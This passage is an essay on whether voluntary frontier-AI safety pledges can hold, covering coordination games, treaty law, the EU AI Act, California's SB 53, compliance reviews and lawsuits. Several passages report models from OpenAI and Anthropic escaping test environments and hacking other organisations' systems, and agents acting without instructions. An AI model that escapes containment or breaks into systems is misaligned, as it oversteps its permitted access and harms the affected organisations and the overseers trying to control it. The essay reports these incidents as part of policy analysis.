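Laboratory experiments show an even stronger effect of size. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) collects results from a game with a similar structure. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7. If everyone picks 7, each earns 90 cents, but a player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents. Picking 1 guarantees 30 cents. By the fifth round, both players were choosing 7 in 86% of pairs, but all players were choosing 7 in only 18% of groups of three and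 in no group of six or more.

These results are discouraging even for an agreement among six companies. But companies can talk to each other, unlike the players. Weber notes that communication helps small groups, although large ones still struggle even when they can communicate.

Weber then tried building large groups from small ones. Groups that started with twelve players always failed. When he started with two and added players gradually, several groups of twelve did better, and some reached the best outcome, but only if the newcomers could see how earlier rounds had gone. This suggests starting AI safety commitments with two or three leading developers, rather than the sixteen companies that began the Seoul commitments, and letting others join after the first developers' record is published.

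LaCroix and Mohseni reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which people copy strategies that work well for others. Cooperation spread more easily when groups were small, cooperating required little of each member, and people thought failure would be serious. They also suggest that letting people choose whether to join could help, because those inclined to cooperate would find each other. However, because they assume that anyone who says they will cooperate does so, their results are relevant to whether companies will sign an agreement but not to whether they will keep it.

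### When breaking the promise pays

So far, a company that breaks the promise alone gets 3, less than the 4 it would get if everyone kept it. Suppose instead that the forbidden model is so profitable that breaking the promise alone is worth 5. Keeping it is still worth 1 + 3*p*, but breaking it is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is exactly 1 more whatever the value of *p*. A company now does better by breaking its promise even if it is certain that all its rivals will keep theirs, and reducing the group from sixteen companies to two doesn't change this.

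The agreement can hold only if the payoffs change. A penalty of more than 1 for any company that breaks the promise makes keeping it the better choice again. If outsiders detect only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than 2.

Game theorists call the original case a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part, and the altered case a Prisoner's Dilemma. Which one describes AI developers depends largely on how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues argue that close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small lead is then worth more. They also point out that companies deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that cheats this year may be penalized by losing the others' cooperation next year. This penalty is less effective if AI advances so quickly that one breach could decide the race.

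OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed slowing down together, which suggests their leaders expect large benefits from shared restraint. But a company that planned to cheat would also want its rivals to agree to slow down.

### Where a penalty could come from

The fifth premise, credibility, therefore matters most when the temptation to cheat is strong. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between pairs of developers that could choose whether to commit to safety. If a developer committed and then cut corners, its rival or an outside institution could slow it down as punishment, but a developer that never committed could take risks freely. With these penalties, voluntary commitments led to good outcomes across the short races studied.

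They preferred this to punishing every risk because some risks in their model are worth taking. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, private and collective interests conflict in the model only when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, taking the risk is better for the developers as a group, and above it they choose safety anyway. But the only harm from a disaster in the model is that the careless developer loses its own winnings. A real disaster could harm people who had no part in the race, so the model understates the case for restricting companies that refuse to commit.

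Damage to a company's reputation is the easiest penalty to impose, and possibly the weakest. Askell and colleagues explain that customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and that much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A company could therefore lose few customers over a breach that put many other people at risk. Audits make a breach more likely to be discovered, but they deter a company only if it loses something when that happens.

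Companies could use a contract to penalize breaches of their safety commitments. Each company could deposit a large sum with a third party and forfeit it if an agreed auditor found a breach. This wouldn't require a treaty, but the companies would still rely on a state, because they would need a court willing to enforce the contract. None of the pledges made so far includes such a deposit.

Most objections to company pledges target this premise. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Joint Commitment needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The heads of the leading companies seem to agree that promises alone are not enough. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei each published a plan that included independent testing and a US-led body. Hassabis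 wanted to model that body on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, which the industry funds and a government regulator supervises (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Even in 2023, the companies that made promises at the White House intended them to last only until regulation covered the same issues (White House, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI*, 2023).

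An American body of this kind could make American companies' promises credible, because a government could punish any company that broke them. It would have much less power over Zhipu in China or Mistral in France. Those companies would probably face a comparable penalty only if their own governments agreed to impose one.

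## The view that only states can make such an agreement hold

Penalizing developers in San Francisco, Beijing and Paris requires several governments, and governments that want to rely on each other usually write a treaty. Some people therefore think that company pledges will always be inadequate and that only an agreement between states can hold. They point to how international law treats a state's promise and to powers that only governments have.

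### What the law of treaties adds

The main rules on treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States never ratified it but accepts most of its rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) covers only treaties between states. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) covers treaties involving bodies such as the United Nations, but neither convention lets a company join a treaty. Only companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced in Seoul in 2024.

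Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, a state must carry out its treaties in good faith, and under Article 27 it cannot use its own law as an excuse for failing to do so. Suppose the United States had agreed by treaty to keep models above a certain threshold off the market. If Congress then failed to pass the necessary law, the country would still be in breach. The Seoul companies similarly promised to "adhere" to their commitments, but those commitments were voluntary.

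Leaving a treaty takes time. A state can withdraw on the terms the treaty sets or with the consent of every other party. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally can't leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then it must give twelve months' notice. Arms control treaties tend to have exit clauses. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a member withdraw after three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The Seoul text has no exit clause, but a company has little need of one because it can rewrite its framework, publish its reasons and remain a signatory.

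Article 60 covers "material" breaches, meaning repudiating the treaty without a ground the Convention accepts or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a larger treaty, the remaining parties can do so by unanimous agreement. Any one of them can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, since a state that keeps disarming while another rearms is in danger. A treaty to stop a race in AI would plausibly qualify too.

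The Seoul text has no equivalent. If one company released a model it had promised to withhold, the other nineteen companies' promises would formally stand, although any of those companies could loosen its own framework in response.

These rules are weaker than they may sound, because the Convention provides no inspectors and a state can usually take another to the International Court of Justice only if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction. The wording of the treaty matters as much as its legal form. If states copied the Seoul text into a treaty word for word, each would have a legal duty to do various things "as appropriate", and it would be very hard to prove that any state had breached it.

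### Powers that only governments have

Most of the practical advantage of a state agreement comes from what each government can do at home.

| | What a government can do | What the Seoul text has |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Pass a law that binds every developer on its territory, including future ones | Promises by the signatories only |
| Inspection | Send inspectors into offices and data centres, and demand records | Outside testing that the companies arrange, and a promise to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" |
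| Penalties | Fine a company, stop its sales or prosecute its managers | None |
| Chips | License exports and make data centres report large purchases | Nothing |

Coverage matters most for companies that don't exist yet. If ten researchers leave a signatory to start their own company, the new company isn't bound by the signatory's promises, but it has to obey the law from its first day.

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, and few companies can make the best ones. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from ASML in the Netherlands. A small number of governments could therefore limit who gets enough chips to train such a model. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the website of a campaign for a slowdown, proposes tracking and guarding chips the way governments track and guard the ingredients of nuclear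 weapons. The comparison is only partly right, because chips have many ordinary uses, China is developing its own, and anyone with a finished model can copy it, which isn't true of enriched uranium. Still, the data centres that train frontier models are large and use a lot of electricity, so they would be hard to hide from inspectors.

A government could use all these powers without a treaty, but it would then have to worry that developers abroad were carrying on without limits. A treaty is meant to remove that worry by obliging each state to use its powers. If one state didn't, the others would have grounds to complain or to suspend their own obligations.

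### Could a company bind itself internationally?

A company can take on duties to a foreign government, but it normally does so by contract. In 1952 the International Court of Justice considered an oil agreement between Iran and a British company, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Britain argued that the agreement was also a treaty between the two states, but the court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

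Contracts of this kind often send disputes to arbitrators, private judges that the two sides choose. Suppose OpenAI agreed to give the British government's AI Security Institute four weeks with each new frontier model before release, and to pay £500 million if it released one early. If OpenAI broke the agreement, Britain could go to the arbitrators and, if it won, ask an American court to make OpenAI pay. The United States and most other countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards under the 1958 New York Convention. OpenAI would then have a definite duty and an outside judge, neither of which it has under the Seoul commitments.

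Such a contract would achieve much less than a treaty could. It would cover only one company and one government. Arbitrators award money more readily than they order a company to stop work, so a rich developer could treat the £500 million as a cost of releasing early. The American government could also forbid OpenAI to hand over the model, and OpenAI would have to obey. The company would have no reason to sign unless Britain offered something in return, such as public contracts. Even then, Britain could collect its money in America only because states had made a treaty about arbitration.

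Deep-sea mining offers a more ambitious model. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to explore the international seabed needs a member state to sponsor it and must sign a contract with an international authority. An AI authority could bind developers directly in the same way. But in 2025 a Canadian mining company whose subsidiaries held such contracts applied instead for permission from the United States, which had never joined the convention. An AI developer that disliked its contract could try the same thing, unless every country with suitable data centres had joined.

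### Calls for an agreement between states

Supporters of government action can still see value in company pledges. Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the Seoul commitments, but he also called the commitments a step towards "an international governance regime", Computer Weekly reported. He didn't say that the regime had to be based on a treaty. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, came closer to asking for a treaty when she called it "vital to get international agreement on the 'red lines'" beyond which AI development would be too dangerous.

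The White House accord of September 2026 drew sharper criticism. Safety advocates objected that "morally binding" is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of self-policing and told Rugaber and colleagues that incidents like the recent hacking by AI models would have greater consequences as the models improved. These are good objections to the accord, but American law could answer them, so they don't by themselves show that a treaty is needed.

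Team Human, a campaign fronted by YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". It wants the United States, China and other major countries to slow down together, under a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries keep their nuclear commitments. The campaign's reasoning follows the Prisoner's Dilemma. It argues that the race "punishes anyone who slows down and falls behind", so governments have to change the rules for everyone at once. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels but not Beijing, although the proposed slowdown also needs China's agreement.

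Several politicians made similar demands that September, when Finland and Norway launched an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), from the Office of the President of Finland, counted twenty-two leaders from twenty countries among the appeal's first supporters. They asked for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

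Others wanted governments to ban superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged them to do so now instead of waiting for another warning shot. In *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan (2026) reported that more than seventy British MPs and peers had asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support a ban, and that his government had replied that this was not the right approach. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, called for a global treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI and for a new international safety agency.

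Burnham has a broader and vaguer agreement in mind. At the UN General Assembly he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, and said that decisions about AI were "too important to be left to chance" and belonged to elected governments (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* covered the speech). On 30 November he set out what he wants from Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

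- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Seoul companies already agreed to outside testing of their models, but they choose the testers and decide how much weight to give the results. Letting independent experts check developers without an invitation would go further. But a compact isn't necessarily a treaty, and G20 countries often agree to non-binding texts. If this compact is also non-binding, governments will face no more penalty for breaking their promises than the companies did.

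### Treaties are slow, and states break them

The Vienna Convention itself took more than ten years to enter into force, from its adoption in May 1969 to January 1980. A treaty adopted today that took as long would enter into force in 2037, when its definition of a frontier model would be long out of date.

But the Convention needed thirty-five ratifications, and treaties between fewer states can move faster. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which stopped most nuclear tests other than underground ones, took effect about two months after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in August 1963, although it took five years counting the intermittent talks that began in 1958. An AI treaty could begin with the United States and China and let others join later, much as Weber's experiments suggest for companies.

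States also break treaties. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly ran a large weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who could have found the programme. In 2019 the United States left a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of violating it. The United States gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, so the rules on breach and withdrawal worked as intended, but they did not preserve the limit on missiles.

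Both cases show that a treaty lasts only while its main parties want it to, and that inspection matters more than whether an agreement is formally a treaty. They offer little support for company pledges, which also lack inspectors and are even easier to leave.

### No such treaty exists

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the development of frontier AI. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States that join it agree to consider banning certain uses of AI, but it sets no limit on the models that companies may build.

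The United States and China have so far only talked about AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Chinese safety organisation, covered the launch of a dialogue in May 2026. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about risks and benefits, with a round planned for November, and a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, noted that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the steps could keep problems from escalating. An incident channel could be valuable in a crisis because it lets one government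 warn the other that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't stop either country's companies from building the model that caused the trouble.

President Trump seems unlikely to go much further. He had said at the UN that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. A few days after Xi left, he told reporters that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading". Neither country joined the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questioned what global rules could achieve without them. The appeal's supporters could still set conditions for selling AI in their own countries, but they couldn't control what an American or Chinese developer trains at home.

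The most serious practical problem for this view is that current American policy prevents an agreement between states. Even if only states can make an agreement hold, there may not be one for several years. American policy could change under the next president or after a bad enough accident, but until then the choice is between weak pledges and no international limits.

### Governments depend on what the companies know

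Governments also learn much of what they know about frontier AI from the companies they might want to restrain. Shortly before his November announcement, Burnham asked Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. It was sensible to ask, but both men run companies with a large stake in the answers.

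This dependence can affect foreign policy. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said that Britain has special access to American models through its AI Security Institute, and that this is partly why the government wants to stay aligned with the United States. He still thought Britain should have joined the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, and a government that fears losing access will find it harder to make demands.

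Britain has begun to reduce the problem by testing models itself. The institute now briefs the prime minister on the risks, and officials have threatened developers with legislation if they don't give the government full sight of new models. A treaty could go further by requiring every member state to make its developers disclose test results and incidents. Governments would still need staff who could understand the results, and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

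## The view that company pledges are a first step towards law

Lawmakers usually know less about frontier AI than the companies they want to regulate, so they need a starting point. People who take a middle view of company pledges think the pledges can provide one. They agree that a pledge can't replace a treaty, but it can get companies to write down how they handle severe risks, and outsiders can then compare what a company wrote with what it does. Once several companies have shown that the practice is workable, a legislature can make it compulsory.

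The Biden administration presented its 2023 commitments as a first step towards rules. Yoshua Bengio was close to this view when he welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Singer's description of Chinese companies' promises as temporary scaffolding is also close to it.

The view implies that voluntary practices will sometimes turn into legal duties. The safety framework is the clearest case so far.

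### From a company document to a legal duty

Anthropic voluntarily published the first framework in September 2023. A month later, the British government asked Anthropic and other leading companies for their safety policies. Sixteen companies later promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, though a company that broke that promise still risked only embarrassment.

Companies' safety frameworks gained legal force in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* identifies two jurisdictions whose rules refer to them, the European Union and California. The EU issued its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a little over two years after one company introduced the idea of such frameworks.

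Company practice influenced the content of European AI law more than the EU's decision to legislate. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, and member states gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that the sixteen companies made their pledges in Seoul. The EU was therefore going to regulate these companies anyway. But the Act doesn't explain in much detail how developers of the most capable models should meet its requirement to assess and reduce severe risks, and the companies' frameworks helped to fill that gap.

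### How the EU's Code of Practice works

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding law. A company signs by having a senior executive send a form to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models. It can then show compliance by following the Code. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

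The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. Its third chapter, on safety and security, is for the few whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

This third chapter overlaps with much of the Seoul commitments but is more specific. A signatory must give the AI Office a safety framework, report to it on each new model, and notify it of serious incidents. The Seoul commitments let companies choose which risks need a threshold, but the Code requires every signatory to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

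The Code is also more specific about who does what inside the company. In Seoul, companies promised to assign roles and responsibilities and provide enough resources, but the text doesn't specify the roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must divide responsibility for risk into four parts: overseeing it, managing it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Their frameworks must describe this division, and the people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

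The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists twenty-one companies that have signed the whole Code. Eight of them also signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A ninth Seoul signatory, xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The other eleven Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese ones, are not on the list.

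Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. It argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Newswav, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). The Act still applies to Meta. Meta's refusal became more important in October 2026, when the company announced that its new Muse Wonder model matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

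Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories to the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused and still operates in Europe. But companies deciding whether to sign the code do face legal pressure that was absent at Seoul, where a company that declined to sign had no underlying law to comply with.

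The Act also applies to foreign developers without a treaty, because it covers any company that offers a model in the EU. Zhipu or MiniMax would have the same duties as Mistral if it sold a sufficiently capable model there. However, a developer can avoid those duties by staying out of the EU market, and the Act can't prevent it from releasing a dangerous model elsewhere.

### Enforcement since August 2026

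Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel through which people who work with AI developers can report violations, but the Seoul commitments have no such channel.

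The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

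In October it emerged that the AI Office had questioned both companies about the break-ins after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Seoul commitments let each company decide how much to disclose, but the AI Act allowed the office to demand more.

The next step may be a formal investigation of each company. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

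The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about the Act's scope. Stanciuc gives the case for the Commission, that the escapes could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the law will be narrower than the pledge in one respect, because the Seoul companies promised to consider risks before and during training, "as appropriate", and not to develop a model at all in extreme cases.

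### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these larger companies must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to explain, among other things:

- how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them
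- what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- how it uses outside evaluators
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models
- how it responds to serious safety incidents, which it must also report to the state.

Much of this list resembles the Seoul text, but the California law covers internal use, which the Seoul text left ambiguous. The law keeps some of the flexibility of the Seoul commitments by letting a company rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days. The Seoul preamble already included a duty to explain changes, but it set no deadline.

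A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If a company skips a required test on one model for three months, a court might find one violation or many.

| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
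|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Companies that signed | Developers of systemic-risk models that signed the Code; others must show compliance another way | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Who receives it | The public | The AI Office | The public |
| Who can act on a breach | Nobody | The AI Office | The state attorney general |
| Largest fine | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

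For a developer with annual sales of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be about $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. A few months' lead over a rival could easily be worth more than $1 million to a company of that size, so the Californian fine probably matters more as a public finding of wrongdoing than as an expense.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. If a company commits in its framework to testing each model for eight weeks, stopping after six is a breach that is easy to prove, but it may not be a breach if the framework says only that testing will last as long as appropriate. Many frameworks already use vague wording like this, and the prospect of a fine could encourage more of it. The EU limits this problem by specifying what a signatory's framework must contain.

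Other states have followed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Its duties are similar to those in California's law and start in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Connecticut passed a broader AI law in May 2026. According to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act Brings New Rules for Developers and Businesses* (2026), it protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, and the state enforces it through its unfair trade practices law. Congress had still not regulated frontier AI by mid-November 2026, though Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) suggested that this might change after Democrats won control in the midterm elections.

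### What a compliance review would examine

A law that requires companies to follow their frameworks works only if somebody can tell whether they do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer check this. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. The reviewer assesses whether the company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good enough to contain the risk, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

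Suppose a framework promises that a specialist team will test every model for biological risk before release. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information, each of which could help a reviewer check that promise. Structural information, such as an organisation chart, would show whether the team exists. Procedural information, such as internal reports, would show whether the team has a method and writes up its results. Operational information comes from people, so the reviewer might ask testers whether managers cut their work short. Technical information, such as computer logs, could show that the team tested an earlier version of the model than the one the company released.

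The reviewer also needs a standard for judging what it finds. The simplest option is to use the framework as it stands, but this is hard if the wording is loose. Another is to turn the framework into a list of controls and check each one. For the biological tests, a control might require a signed report on the final version of the model, dated before its release. A third is to rate how well developed each of the company's processes is.

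Accounting firms know how to run a formal review but may know little about AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR are in the opposite position. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them in all but the simplest of three versions:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
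| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect on the company's plans | None | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
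| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would give outsiders very little. A company could fail its review, announce that a review had taken place, and release its model on schedule. Six American companies must hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and those auditors could carry out any of these kinds of review or look at something else.

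Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because employees tend to work more carefully when they know an audit is coming. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

Published reviews can also show companies how reliable their rivals are. In the earlier example of a promise among five companies, a company should keep the promise only if it thinks each of the others is at least about 84% likely to do so. If reviews raised its estimate from 80% to 90%, keeping the promise would become the better choice. Reviews could therefore help even without a fine, as long as no company gains more by cheating alone than by cooperating. They would have the opposite effect if they showed that rivals were falling short of the promise.

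Security is probably the most serious difficulty. A reviewer may see how a company protects its model weights, and that information would be valuable to a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend measures used in other sensitive industries, such as logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping some documents in a guarded room. These precautions slow down reviews, which already take money and managers' time. Some of that time and money is needed whatever the scope of the review, so the burden is greater for small developers. A mistaken review could also falsely reassure the public.

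### Can a court enforce a public promise?

American law already offers one way to punish a company for breaking a promise it didn't have to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a false statement to customers can be deceptive even if no law required the company to say anything. In 2011, for example, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its own privacy promises. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

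A safety framework is harder to enforce in this way. A regulator would have a fairly ordinary deception case if a company falsely told customers that it had tested a model for biological risk. But the strongest promise in the Seoul text depends on whether the companies themselves "assess" that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it is very hard to prove that a company did not believe its own assessment. The regulator would usually also have to show that the statement mattered to customers, many of whom have never heard of the Seoul commitments. The preamble also allows changes of approach, which would give the company a further defence.

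SB 53 removes some of these obstacles in California. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, and the attorney general doesn't have to show that a customer relied on the statements. The law thus builds on the company's own pledge by adding a state penalty.

Regulators have begun to use the older laws too. The FTC has demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report mentioned in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive under the state's deceptive practices law. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes the claim that OpenAI misled the public by marketing ChatGPT as safe. The suit comes close to enforcing a public safety statement, but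 the harms it alleges, such as suicides and addiction among children, differ from those the Seoul commitments address.

On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits filed a broader lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a court to bar the companies from further developing their most advanced models.

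The suit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. As Bot Mutiny summarises it, the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- putting models into use that could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
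- putting models into use that their developers could lose control of.

The non-profits also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms the public's health or comfort. Their evidence includes incidents in which AI agents acted without instructions, and the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with agents that escaped from OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform. It then quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

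Breaking a safety pledge is not among the five practices. The quotations from Altman and Amodei are warnings about danger, not promises about what their companies would do. The suit could therefore end either way without settling whether commitments like those made in Seoul are enforceable. Unlike an attorney general, the non-profits can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. As of 13 November no court had ruled on the suit and no defendant had filed a response.

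Suits like this could lead companies to say less, because a frank warning or a specific promise might be used against them in court. A separate lawsuit accuses several of the same companies of agreeing to slow down, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A legal duty to publish a framework limits this pressure to stay silent, because a company can't avoid the risk by publishing nothing.

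### Do pledges delay the law?

Critics of this view think that pledges delay legislation, because politicians feel less pressure to act on a problem that somebody already seems to be dealing with. When politicians do legislate, the critics say, they start from a text that the companies wrote.

Public Citizen has accused AI companies of bad faith most directly. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published a letter warning of cyberattacks that use AI. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accuses them of simultaneously fighting to weaken or block safeguards. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports the group's complaint that the industry had spent years trying to prevent regulation.

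California's history gives this objection some support. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general sue developers over severe harm from their models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mostly penalises companies for departing from documents they wrote themselves. In Washington, Trump has defended self-policing as the right approach, not as preparation for a law.

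Defenders of pledges can reply that the EU and California both passed laws after the companies had made their promises, so the promises didn't prevent legislation. They can add that early rules based on existing practice are easier to pass and harder for companies to call impossible. A company that has published thresholds since 2023 can't easily argue in 2026 that nobody knows how to write them. A legislature can also tighten a weak law later.

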